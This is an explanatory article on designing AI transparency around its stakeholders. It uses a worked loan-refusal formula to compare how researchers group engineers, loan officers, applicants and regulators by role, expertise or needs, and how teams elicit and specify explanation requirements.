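# Designing AI transparency for its stakeholders: what engineers, data scientists, end users and others need to know

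## What does it mean to design AI transparency around the people who use it?

AI transparency means giving people the information they need to understand an artificial intelligence system well enough for their own purposes. Researchers call these people stakeholders, and they include everyone who builds, runs, uses or checks the system, as well as everyone it helps make decisions about. Revealing a system's inner workings is one way to do this, but often not the best. Publishing a formula may not help readers understand the system, and a buyer may need only a one-page note on where it fails.

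MYCIN, a program that researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind each diagnosis. Most AI systems now use machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past examples. The model may contain billions of numerical settings that no person wrote or can read as rules. Explainable AI, or XAI, is a research field that developed to describe what such models do. Much of its research starts with the model and what can be extracted from it. Designing transparency around people means considering who will use the system and what task they have to do before choosing a technique.

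### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores every application with this formula, counting income and debt in thousands:

score = 20 + 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt + 5 × years in the job

A lender requires a score of at least 45 for a loan. The score starts at 20, adds 0.6 times the applicant's income, subtracts 0.8 times their debt, and adds 5 for each year in their job. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 1 year in the job, so they score 20 + 24 − 16 + 5 = 33 and the lender refuses. The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 15 and 4 years in the job, and scores 20 + 30 − 12 + 20 = 58.

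Real credit models use more facts and combine them in more complicated ways. This model is simple enough that the lender could print all of it on the refusal letter, but the applicant might still not know whether to dispute the decision, wait a year or try another bank.

### What the terms mean

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of transparency. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) consider a system transparent when the relevant people can form an appropriate understanding of what it can do, its limits, how it works and how to use or control its outputs. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, follow a European Commission expert group in dividing transparency into traceability (developers document their choices and assumptions), communication (developers are open about how they use the technology and its limits)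 and intelligibility (people can understand and monitor the system's behaviour).

An explanation is narrower. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, treats it as an answer to a why-question. Interpretability, in the definition Miller adopts, is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". A person can reach that understanding through an explanation, or directly if the model is simple enough. Miller also separates explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. A lender that writes "we refuse some loans to protect borrowers from debt" justifies its refusal without explaining how it reached the decision. Many authors use these words interchangeably, so readers have to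 check which one is meant.

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had expected. When the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", they may be comparing the refusal with an approval, with a colleague on the same salary who got a loan, or with their own successful application last year. Each comparison needs a different answer. According to Miller, the designer often has to guess the comparison or find a way to ask for it, but once it is clear, the answer only has to cover the causes that differ between the two cases.

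Functional understanding is knowing what a system can do and where it fails, while mechanistic understanding is knowing how it works inside. A loan officer who has learned that a system's credit scores are unreliable for people who have just changed careers has functional understanding. Someone who knows that the system adds five points for each year in a job has mechanistic understanding, but may not know whether those points predict repayment.

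Finally, everyone comes to a system with a mental model, their own picture of what it does and how, assembled from experience, news coverage and guesswork. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the case of Anne, who believes that a lender turned her down because her salary is too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. Good information would correct her mental model. But Liao and Vaughan warn that mental models are often hard to change once formed, even when people know of evidence against them.

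### The main forms of transparency

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes the two best-known methods. SHAP averages the difference an input makes across all possible combinations of the other inputs, and LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. According to the post, an assumption behind such tools distorts their explanations.

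A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In a standard example, which Buchholz repeats, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Such an explanation contains no information about the model's internal calculations.

Documentation describes a model or a dataset as a whole. A "model card" describes a model's inputs and outputs, training data, intended uses and test results. A "datasheet" is a similar document for a dataset, and records why and how its makers collected the data. Developers, outside auditors and researchers also publish evaluations, which report how well a system performs overall or for different groups of people and conditions. Separate results matter because a system can perform well on average but badly for a particular group.

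An uncertainty estimate shows the user how likely an output is to be wrong, either as a probability or in looser terms such as "low confidence". It helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 80% certain are right about 80% of the time.

Documentation and evaluations mostly support functional understanding, while explanations are mostly meant to support mechanistic understanding. Which of the five is best depends on who is asking and why.

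### Transparency as a means to a goal

The central principle of human-centred work on transparency is that transparency should be judged by whether it helps stakeholders achieve their goals. Vaughan and Wallach ask that stakeholders be able to understand and monitor systems "to the extent necessary to achieve their goals". Microsoft's *Human-Centered Transparency & Intelligibility in AI*, which describes a research programme to which they and Liao have contributed, uses much the same wording. The amount of transparency needed therefore depends on the goal, and someone who generates a poem for fun needs very little. A team also has to name the goal before it can choose a test, and "users liked it" or "users trusted it more" will usually be the wrong one.

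Vaughan and Wallach illustrate the last point with a system that rated schoolteachers and predicted that one teacher's quality had changed dramatically from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores, and an explanation that made this plain would have given the school's administrators grounds to trust the system less. That explanation would have failed if judged by whether it increased trust, even though it would have served the administrators' goal of judging how much weight the rating deserved.

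The principle answers a complaint by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), who argued in *Explainable AI* that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They took the phrase "inmates running the asylum" from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for people like themselves. On this view, the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will make sense to anybody else. Miller and colleagues checked the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 on-topic research and position papers, 11 cited no social-science research on how people explain things, and only 4 evaluated their method with data from studies of human behaviour. They presented the count as illustrative, and they did not want human experiments in every paper, since cheaper proxy tests have a place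 early in development.

Eight years later, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) published a much larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on the subject in a publications database and searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The search returned 253 papers, of which 128, or 0.7% of all 18,254, had tested their explanations on people. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search would have missed user studies described in other words. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five evaluated with users. Even one in five is low for a field whose central claim is that it makes AI understandable to people.

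*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) credits the complaint with more influence. It describes a "substantial paradigm shift" afterwards, with much of the later research acknowledging the goals and expectations of the person who receives an explanation. Both accounts can be right, because it is easier to acknowledge the recipient in a paper's introduction than to recruit people such as loan officers for an experiment.

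Researchers also disagree somewhat about the remedy. Miller proposes building on social science findings that people want explanations that say why one thing happened rather than another, select one or two causes from many, and fit the conversation. Vaughan and Wallach consider this necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can have all of these properties and still fail a particular person with a particular task. They want researchers to state a hypothesis about who will be able to do what, and then test it.

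Buchholz bases the philosophical argument on means-end epistemology, which holds that people ought to adopt a method of inquiry if and only if it furthers their end. Applied to AI, this means that a request for an explanation must specify a topic (what is to be explained), a stakeholder (to whom) and a goal (why) before anyone can say which instrument is suitable. Specifying the stakeholder alone is not enough, because the same person can ask questions that call for different instruments. For example, a loan applicant who is curious about machine learning may ask why the lender refused, and then ask how the system works inside. The more exactly someone states the end, the fewer instruments are suitable. It also follows that nobody can call an explanation method good or bad before stating what it is for.

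Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the principle measurable. They describe the user's task as a choice between actions, where the payoff depends on a fact the user does not yet know. R(base) is the best average payoff available to someone who knows only the base rates, and R(details) is the best average payoff for an ideal reasoner who also sees the details of each case. The difference, R(details) − R(base), is the most that any explanation of those details could add. In their worked example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy that finds none is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth 0.5. With hospital data, the difference was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R(base), so explanations could improve the doctor's decisions. Measuring whether a given explanation does help doctors requires an experiment.

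In their mathematical analysis, an explanation cannot contain more information about the patient than the case details and the model's prediction, because a program computes it from them. An ideal reasoner would therefore gain nothing from it. Explanations can help only because real people miss some of what the facts in front of them imply, so an explanation's value depends on the particular people using it and cannot be determined from the model alone. The method requires a fact, such as a biopsy result, that would settle whether the decision was right. It works less well when a loan applicant wants to know whether a refusal was fair, since people may disagree about what would settle that.

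The principle doesn't settle whose goal counts. Miller observes that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it may want different things. If the explainer's aim is to win trust, a convincing explanation could serve better than the true one. A lender may want an applicant to accept a refusal quietly, while the applicant wants to overturn it, so an explanation that works for the lender can fail the applicant completely. The claim that transparency serves "the stakeholder" is therefore vague unless it specifies which one.

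### Five people, one refusal

Lending has long been a common example of how far these goals diverge. In the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, staff of the UK's financial regulator and the Bank of England say the explanation required depends on the type of decision and on who is asking. IBM's explanation toolkit grew out of *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), in which a loan officer checks a recommended approval by looking at similar applicants whom the lender also approved. The toolkit's online demonstration, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), gives the data scientist an overview of the whole model and the bank customer a reason for one result. According to *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019), learning that the lender refused an applicant because their credit score resembled another person's might help an AI engineer, but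 is of little or no use to the applicant. Jung and Bracke (2019), also on the Bank of England's staff blog, add that a bank manager or regulator may want to know how the model works as a whole, not just the main drivers of a single decision.

For the applicant who scored 33, the questions might run as follows.

| Who is asking | What they are trying to do | What they ask about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
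| Data scientist, who trained the model | Find and correct faults in the model | Does the formula misjudge people who are new in a job? Do the weights match how past borrowers repaid? |
| Engineer, who keeps the system running | Make sure the live system does what it should | Did the right figures arrive, in the right units? Is this the version of the formula that the team tested? |
| Loan officer, who can overrule the score | Decide this case well | Is this one of the cases where the score is wrong? Do I know something about the applicant that the formula leaves out? |
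| Applicant | Get a loan, or contest the refusal | Why me? What would have to change, and could I change it? Are the figures about me correct? |
| Regulator | Check that the lender treats people lawfully | Does the formula put some groups at a disadvantage? Can the lender give a true reason for each refusal? Will the model behave the same way next year? |

The formula does not contain the answers to several of these questions, such as whether the applicant's debt is really 20, who chose the threshold of 45, and whom to call about a mistake. Liao and Vaughan make the more general point that people often need to know about the organisation and setting around a model, as well as the model itself, to reach their goals.

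## Who are the stakeholders, and how should they be sorted?

The five people who asked about the refused loan differ in their jobs, in how much they know about machine learning and lending, and in what they are trying to do. Researchers disagree about which of these differences designers should use to group stakeholders. A lender that groups people by job will give all its loan officers the same screen, while one that groups them by knowledge may give a new recruit and a veteran different screens.

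### Sorting by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that whether a system is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it. They defined six roles by a person's relation to the system and applied them to several scenarios, including a loan application.

| Role | In the loan case | What this person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | To understand the system well enough to make it more accurate, safer or less biased |
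| Operator | Customer-facing staff who enter data and receive the score | To give the system the right inputs and pass on useful information |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide what follows from a score | To make good decisions |
| Decision subject | The applicant | To know the reason for a decision, and to challenge or change it |
| Data subject | Past applicants whose records trained the model | To know how the system uses their data, and perhaps to have the lender delete it |
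| Examiner | Staff of a regulator or ombudsman | To audit the system or investigate a past decision |

The roles help predict what information people need. Creators and examiners need explanations of particular outputs as well as information about the system's internals and training data. Data subjects never see an output, so only the information about internals and training data is useful to them. An examiner investigating an old loan refusal needs the same explanation that was available at the time, so the lender has to store its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly.

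Roles also show where people's interests conflict. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the system well will game it. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owners use the roles to decide who may see what. For example, a lender could let its staff compare an applicant with similar past borrowers, but keep that comparison from the applicant because it would reveal other people's data.

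In the same year, the same five researchers also divided stakeholders by their motives. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, describe four communities:

- Developers build applications and want explanations that help them test and debug.
- Theorists want to understand how deep neural networks work, mainly to advance the science.
- Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that systems are fair and accountable.
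- Users want help in deciding whether to act on an output, or in justifying what they did.

Developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the literature on explanation, and users generally do not contribute to it.

Preece and colleagues connect these motives to a distinction in software engineering between verification, which means checking that a team built the system right, and validation, which means checking that it built the right system. For the loan formula, verification would mean checking that the software multiplies income by 0.6. Validation would mean checking whether income, debt and years in the job are a sensible basis for lending. Preece and colleagues suggest, while admitting that they may be overgeneralising, that developers and theorists care more about verification and want to see a model's inner workings, whereas users and ethicists care more about validation, so explanations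 such as similar past cases often suit them better.

The user community is broad. In the paper's insurance example, it includes the employee who works with the tool, the company's director and the clients who buy policies. By the same reasoning, a loan officer and a refused applicant are both users, although the officer makes the decision that affects the applicant. According to a footnote, people in the applicant's position might belong with the ethicists instead, depending on how much power they feel they have.

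Other researchers' lists are longer or shorter. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) uses interviews with practitioners to identify three roles, which are model builders, model breakers and model consumers. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which focuses on safety, lists eight classes, including insurers, courts and accident investigators. It separates mortgage applicants, who are affected by the system's prediction but never use it, from expert users such as clinicians, who work with the system and may have to answer for the consequences.

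### Sorting by expertise

Another approach groups people by what they know. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises a scale by Mohseni and colleagues that runs from novices, who use AI daily but know little about machine learning, through data experts, who use it for analysis, to AI experts, who build models. Designers who use such scales typically give teaching materials to novices and debugging tools to experts. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also prefers grouping people by expertise rather than role, and argues that most users are domain experts, data analysts or data scientists.

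A person can be an expert in one subject and a novice in another, so *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. According to the survey, people with more domain knowledge rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. A doctor, for example, may be able to choose a treatment from the patient's records and may find it more useful to know how the model works overall. This complicates the common assumption that users want reasons for one case and only developers want to understand the whole model.

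### Describing knowledge and needs separately

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to both approaches. They argue that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need. Role schemes assume that creators need detailed debugging tools because they are experts in machine learning, but an auditor might want the same detail without that expertise. "Model consumer" could describe both a doctor and a patient. Most role schemes let one person hold several roles but still present each role as fairly static, even though someone who has worked with a model for a year may need different things from it than they did on the first day.

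They object that a single scale from novice to expert leaves out lived experience and knowledge that carries over from other fields. In one study they cite, medical practitioners who wanted an introduction to AI already understood that a model's output would be imperfect, because they had worked with other clinical technology.

Both approaches also infer people's needs from their category, which makes some needs hard to notice. For example, debugging looks like a need only developers have, even though the people affected by a system's errors are often the first to spot them.

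Suresh and colleagues propose describing stakeholders' knowledge and needs separately. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is the theory people learn through education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theories with tools, which people learn through practice. Personal knowledge includes memories, lived experience and cultural values, and is hard to write down.

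Each kind of knowledge can concern machine learning, the data domain (here, lending) or the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people encounter the system. The table shows the nine combinations for lending. The numbers are how many of 58 papers on interpretability mentioned people with each kind of knowledge.

| | Machine learning | Data domain | Milieu |
|---|---|---|---|
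| Formal | The mathematics of fitting a model (15 papers) | Theories of credit risk, lending law (19) | Research on housing discrimination (4) |
| Instrumental | Skill with machine learning toolkits (23) | Practice in reading credit files (17) | Familiarity with everyday AI such as virtual assistants (10) |
| Personal | Tricks of the trade for choosing a model's settings (2) | Memories of past borrowers (12) | Experience of being poor, or of being refused before (13) |

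The framework divides needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it, which each take more than one step to reach. Seven shorter-term objectives sit below these. The last column gives examples of who might have each objective in the loan case.

| Objective | Papers (of 58) | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | 21 | A data scientist, or a loan officer who keeps seeing the same mistake |
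| Ensure that the system complies with standards or regulations | 17 | A regulator, or the lender's own auditors |
| Work out how to act on an output | 13 | A loan officer, or an applicant wondering whether to wait a year |
| Justify an action based on an output | 21 | A loan officer facing a disappointed applicant |
| Understand how one's data is being used | 6 | An applicant, or a past borrower |
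| Learn about the domain | 10 | An analyst studying why people repay |
| Contest a decision | 7 | An applicant, a lawyer or a campaigner |

At the bottom are five concrete tasks:

- judging whether one prediction is reliable
- detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour
- finding out what information the model uses
- finding out how different factors influence the output
- learning the model's strengths and limitations

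One task can serve several objectives. A loan applicant may look for discrimination so they can contest a refusal, while a loan officer may look for it to decide how much weight to give the score.

### The loan officer and the applicant

In Tomsett's scheme, the loan officer from the earlier example is an operator, because she works with the system, and an executor, because she can overrule it. The applicant is a decision subject. From these labels alone, a designer can see that the officer needs help making a good decision and the applicant needs reasons to act on or dispute.

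They do not distinguish one loan officer from another. Suppose one has spent twenty years in lending and another started last month. Both see that the applicant scored 33, including 5 points for one year in the job. The average applicant's four years earn 20 points, which would have raised the score to 48, enough to pass. The veteran may question the refusal on this information alone, because she remembers borrowers who changed employer within the same profession and repaid without trouble. The new officer has no such memories and needs test results showing how well the score works for people who have recently changed jobs. In the framework's terms, the two share an objective but differ in their personal knowledge of the data domain.

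Applicants also differ, sometimes in what they want as well as in what they know. Someone who still hopes to borrow from this lender could benefit from knowing that an income of 60 would have earned approval. Suresh and colleagues describe a mortgage applicant who wants to contest a refusal in a redlined neighbourhood, one where lenders historically refused to lend, often because of the residents' race. A message about earning more puts the burden on this applicant to change, whereas evidence that the system treats the neighbourhood unfairly would help them fight the decision. A designer who knew only that both people are decision subjects could easily give them the same letter.

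The evidence for the framework is limited. The researchers coded the 58 papers themselves and found a place for nearly everything in them about stakeholders. This shows that the vocabulary covers the literature, but not that designers who use it produce better explanations. The coding also revealed gaps in the literature. Few papers dealt with contesting decisions or with how people's data is used, and those that did mostly argued for these needs on legal grounds without building tools to meet them.

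The researchers left out one need, persuasion, because it comes from the company that deploys a system, not from the person who receives the explanation. They also found that personal knowledge, which distinguishes the two loan officers, was the hardest kind to define.

### What professionals said in interviews

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI: Roles and Stakeholders, Desirements and Challenges*, tested some of these assumptions by interviewing 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and covered how participants had learned what their systems do and what else they wanted to know.

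All but two participants had experience in more than one role. Four described themselves as end users even though their main job was something else. People in different roles often wanted the same things explained in the same way. For example, legal and contracting staff had similar needs. Both end users and policy analysts might need to know about edge cases, the unusual situations in which a system is most likely to fail.

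Many participants learned more from other people than from prepared explanations. One said that sitting next to a developer and asking "a lot of dumb questions" worked better than going through the sales staff. Some relied on professional networks, and one turned to YouTube. The researchers concluded that stakeholders need access to trusted engineers and vendors as well as explanations.

Participants also had to explain systems to others. One imagined having to tell a commander, "I do not really know how this answer came out". He dealt with this by changing the inputs to see what happened, checking the output against his own analysis, or not using the tool. An explanation that satisfies the person who receives it may still not be good enough to pass on.

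Only about half of the 18 participants said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Just three said explicitly that they wanted to know how the AI works, and several said they did not need to know. Yet 11 said that they or others sometimes had to examine the technical details. Hoffman and colleagues reconcile these answers by pointing out that people differ in skill, style and immediate goals, and that someone who trusts the developers may not need an explanation of their own.

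The sample was small, and everyone in it was a mid-career or senior professional with a postgraduate degree. The study therefore provides little evidence about refused applicants, who usually have no engineer to consult. But if even these professionals do not each fit into a single group, it is hard to defend a scheme that requires everyone to fit into one.

Hoffman and colleagues still recommend talking about roles instead of stakeholder groups, because a person can move between roles during a single project. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) similarly read the interviews as evidence that people adopt the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that are not their own. A role in this sense describes what someone is doing at the moment, which is close to what Suresh and colleagues call an objective.

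### The case for keeping roles

Sorting stakeholders by role is appealing because a team can usually do it before meeting anyone. A lender knows who its loan officers are, but it has no record of what each of them remembers about past borrowers, and it knows even less about the applicants. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) sorts by role for a fraud-detection system that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day. It divides stakeholders into compliance, users and developers, and reports that they fit these categories "directly and cleanly". The user group fits less cleanly, because it combines analysts who can override a blocked payment with customer service agents.

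Roles are sometimes hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about who the executor is when a system advises on medical treatment. The doctor recommends a treatment and would have to answer for it, but the patient makes the final choice, or a parent or guardian does if the patient cannot.

A stronger argument for sorting stakeholders by role is that law and organisations already assign responsibilities that way. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the IEEE P7001 standard on transparency sets a separate scale for each of five groups, including end users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. When something goes wrong, an investigator needs to know who was responsible for what, and can't work that out from a description of people's knowledge and goals.

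However, these legal roles do not match the roles that researchers use. A lender that builds its own credit model could be both provider and deployer, while the loan officer, as an employee, would be neither. Hummel and colleagues studied a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. The clinicians are responsible for the decision, but the Act specifies little about what they need beyond requiring that people can oversee the system effectively. A company could meet its duties towards every role named in the law and still leave its end users poorly informed.

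### Taxonomies from 2025 and 2026

Newer work accepts many of the criticisms but still sorts people by role. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on professional titles and say designers should classify people by their goals. But their own scheme has four roles, each with fixed levels of domain and technical knowledge. Operators, such as bankers, have high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge. Subjects, such as bank customers, are low on both, which would be wrong for an accountant or data scientist who applies for a loan. They acknowledge that one person can hold several roles, and offer the scheme as guidance.

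The list of roles is still growing. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds lawyers who represent people harmed by a decision, since these lawyers may be unable to audit a system or understand its raw results. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) notes that largely the same stakeholder groups appear in the research literature and in frameworks from the US standards institute NIST, the EU's expert group and the OECD. This agreement makes roles a convenient way to sort stakeholders, but people in the same role may still need different explanations.

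*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) offers some evidence on how much a job title indicates about a person. The researchers asked 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering, to rate their own skills in seven areas. Data scientists had fairly broad expertise, while the others were stronger in particular areas, so a job title does give some information about knowledge. When the researchers sorted the same people by expertise and by how far they trusted AI with delegated work, they counted seven trusting experts, one sceptical expert, seven trusting novices and five sceptical novices. The sample is too small to estimate how common each type is, but it suggests that experts and novices alike can differ in how readily they hand work to AI. Sorting stakeholders by role or expertise alone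 would miss that difference.

*Explanation for Whom?*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, focuses on the questions people ask rather than the kinds of people they are. A developer and a regulator can study the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. The abstract proposes keeping one record per decision, which would answer several legitimate questions and show where the answers differ. Designers would not have to guess what people want to know based on labels such as "loan officer" or "applicant", but someone would still have to decide which questions are legitimate.

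Dhar and colleagues illustrate their scheme with an imagined case, and much of the other work rests on literature reviews or single applications, so the dispute remains unsettled. A direct test would have design teams use different schemes to build explanations for the same system, and would then measure how well loan officers and applicants did with those explanations.

Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to use roles to find the people involved and assign responsibilities, and to use knowledge and objectives to decide what each person should see. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) partly supports this approach. It keeps Tomsett's roles but also tells designers to gather requirements from representative samples of all the system's stakeholders, because a list of roles cannot supply those requirements by itself.

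## How does a team find out what each group needs to know?

Asking stakeholders what they want to know is less reliable than it sounds. People tend to say yes when someone offers an explanation, because the drawbacks don't occur to them. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) mention this "why-not mentality" in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, along with hypothetical bias, in which people misjudge what they would want in a situation they have only imagined. Most working methods therefore start from something more concrete, such as a list of questions, a user's complaint or a description of one task.

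### The question bank

In 2020, Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller published a list of questions that users ask about AI systems. They had interviewed 20 designers about 16 machine learning applications and collected more than 50 questions. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, present the questions in nine categories. The table applies these categories to the lender's formula and to the applicant who scored 33 but needed 45 for a loan.

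| Category | A question in the loan case | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the lender score people in general? | The formula or, for a complex model, a simpler model that approximates it |
| Why | Why did I score so low? | A feature attribution. The applicant is 25 points below the average applicant: 15 for time in the job, 6 for income and 4 for debt |
| Why not | Why did my colleague on the same salary get a loan when I didn't? | A comparison. The colleague has the same debt but four years in the job, and scores 48 |
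| How to be that | What would get me approved? | A counterfactual explanation, such as an income of 60 or a debt of 5 |
| How to still be this | (From the average applicant, who passed) How much more debt could I take on? | A safe range. Debt could rise from 15 to 31 |
| What if | What if I paid off half my debt? | A new calculation. The score would be 41, still a refusal |
| Performance | How often is the score wrong? | Test results, overall and for particular groups |
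| Data | Whose loans did the lender learn from? | A datasheet |
| Output | What does a score of 33 mean, and what may staff do with it? | Documentation of the system's intended uses |

Explanation algorithms do not compute the answers to the last three kinds of question, so a team that starts by choosing an algorithm can easily miss them.

Liao and her collaborators later turned the bank into a design method. The team does user research to find out which questions matter, chooses techniques that can answer them, and then revises the design with users. The team should also record when each question comes up. A doctor new to a risk-assessment system wants an overview of it, but later, when treating a patient, wants the reasons for that patient's score.

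Designers supplied the questions in the question bank on behalf of users, so it may lack questions from people designers never meet, such as a refused loan applicant. People also don't ask about things they wrongly believe they know. A loan officer who assumes that a score of 33 means a 33% chance of repayment won't ask what it means. Liao and Varshney describe another method, by Eiband and colleagues, that could catch this mistake. Experts set out what users ought to understand, researchers find out what users currently believe, and the team explains the difference.

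### From a question to a requirement

"Applicants want to know why" is too vague for developers to build or test. They need a requirement, which in software engineering is a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to check.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines several earlier definitions into a template that specifies which group must understand which aspect of a system, in which context and for which goal. The paper's running example shows why context matters. Bob tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later, he learns from an app that the machine was cleaning itself. The explanation is true and easy to understand, but it comes too late to help him at the machine.

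The template comes with nine supporting requirements. The system must be able to produce explanations, which requires models of the user, the surroundings and itself. It must be able to adapt an explanation's presentation, content, timing and scope. The explanation must be understandable, correct and "good", which Leue and colleagues define as both correct and measurably helpful, so a team must plan a test of whether it helps. To ensure correctness, developers must be able to derive each explanation from provably correct models of the system and its context. That may be realistic for a coffee machine whose makers specified its behaviour, but it is much harder for a neural network. Leue and colleagues tried out their list on only two imagined traffic scenarios.

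Obaidi and colleagues studied how to word such requirements. They screened 70 papers and kept eight, interviewed three developers, and asked 20 practitioners to rate 21 qualities that a written requirement might have. Their guideline includes ten of these: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structure, singularity (covering only one thing), objectivity, defined terms and completeness. The writer names the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome, and replaces words like "intuitive" with something measurable.

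For example, a lender might start with "The system should give loan officers user-friendly explanations." A testable version could be:

> When a loan officer opens a refused application, the screen shows how often the score was wrong for past borrowers who had been in their jobs about as long as the applicant. In testing, at least 90% of officers can then correctly tell whether the score is less reliable than usual for this applicant.

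The lender could now find out if the screen has failed, but it would still have to justify the 90% figure and run another test to learn whether officers also make better decisions.

The practitioners often chose correctness as one of the most important qualities, but the researchers left it out of the guideline because nobody can judge it from a requirement's wording alone. A requirement can meet all ten criteria and still specify an explanation the stakeholder doesn't need.

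Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool in which an older language model, GPT-4o-mini, drafts a requirement, scores it on each quality and suggests repairs. Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool, based on needs users had expressed in app reviews. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, though practice may account for some of the drop because everyone did the manual task first. Eighteen developers then rated both sets of requirements, and the ratings showed no significant difference in how well written they were or how much they would help with implementation. One of the tool's weakest requirements called for explanations to "make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand". It did not specify which parts were confusing or how to check that they had become clearer.

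The tool offers three responses to a need: a reply to the user, an explanation inside the application, or a change to the system that makes an explanation less necessary. Teams working on transparency could easily overlook the third. If applicants keep asking why a form rejects their income figure, for example, the lender may do better to fix the form than to explain the rejection.

### Finding needs before the software exists

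App reviews are only available once people are using a system. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) tested use case tables, which teams can have much earlier. These planning documents list, step by step, what a user does and how the system responds, including when something goes wrong. In a loan system, one step might be "the officer submits the application" and the next "the system displays a score".

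Thirteen employees of the company Avacon Netz read twelve of these tables. Six described Microsoft Teams, which they already used at work, and six described Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids that the company had recently introduced. Next to each step, they typed anything they wanted explained. Two researchers independently sorted the notes into categories, agreeing 76% of the time, and a third helped settle the disagreements. After the researchers discarded remarks such as "very good", 153 explanation needs remained.

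Envilio accounted for 105 of the 153 needs and Teams for 48, even though the Teams tables had more steps. Participants mostly wanted to know what the system was doing (67 needs) or how to operate it (52). Another 23 needs concerned specialist knowledge and terms, and ten concerned privacy or security. Only one was about the user interface, which the tables hardly describe.

Each person found about twelve needs in roughly 45 minutes. For comparison, Burgath and colleagues cite earlier studies in which interviews produced about twelve needs per person in 34 minutes, focus groups produced five to ten in about an hour, and an online survey produced about two. Interviews were quicker for participants but also required an interviewer's time.

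These counts show that people can find questions in a table, but they don't measure how much the questions matter. The researchers have yet to check whether the same needs arise when people use the software. The tables also described finished programs, which may be easier to imagine than planned ones. A team planning a new credit model might get fewer or vaguer notes.

Teams can combine open questions with prepared lists. Obaidi and colleagues describe an industrial case study in which participants first named their needs freely and then saw a set of categories. Seeing the categories increased the number and variety of needs they reported. A team could use the question bank the same way, after people have named their needs unprompted.

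### Choosing the technique last

In stakeholder-first design, a team lists the stakeholders, sets out their goals, writes down the purpose of each explanation as a question it should answer, and only then chooses a technique. The goals fall into six categories: validity, trust, learning and support, recourse, fairness, and privacy. When choosing a technique, the team decides whether to explain the data, the algorithm or the outcome, and whether to cover one case or the whole system.

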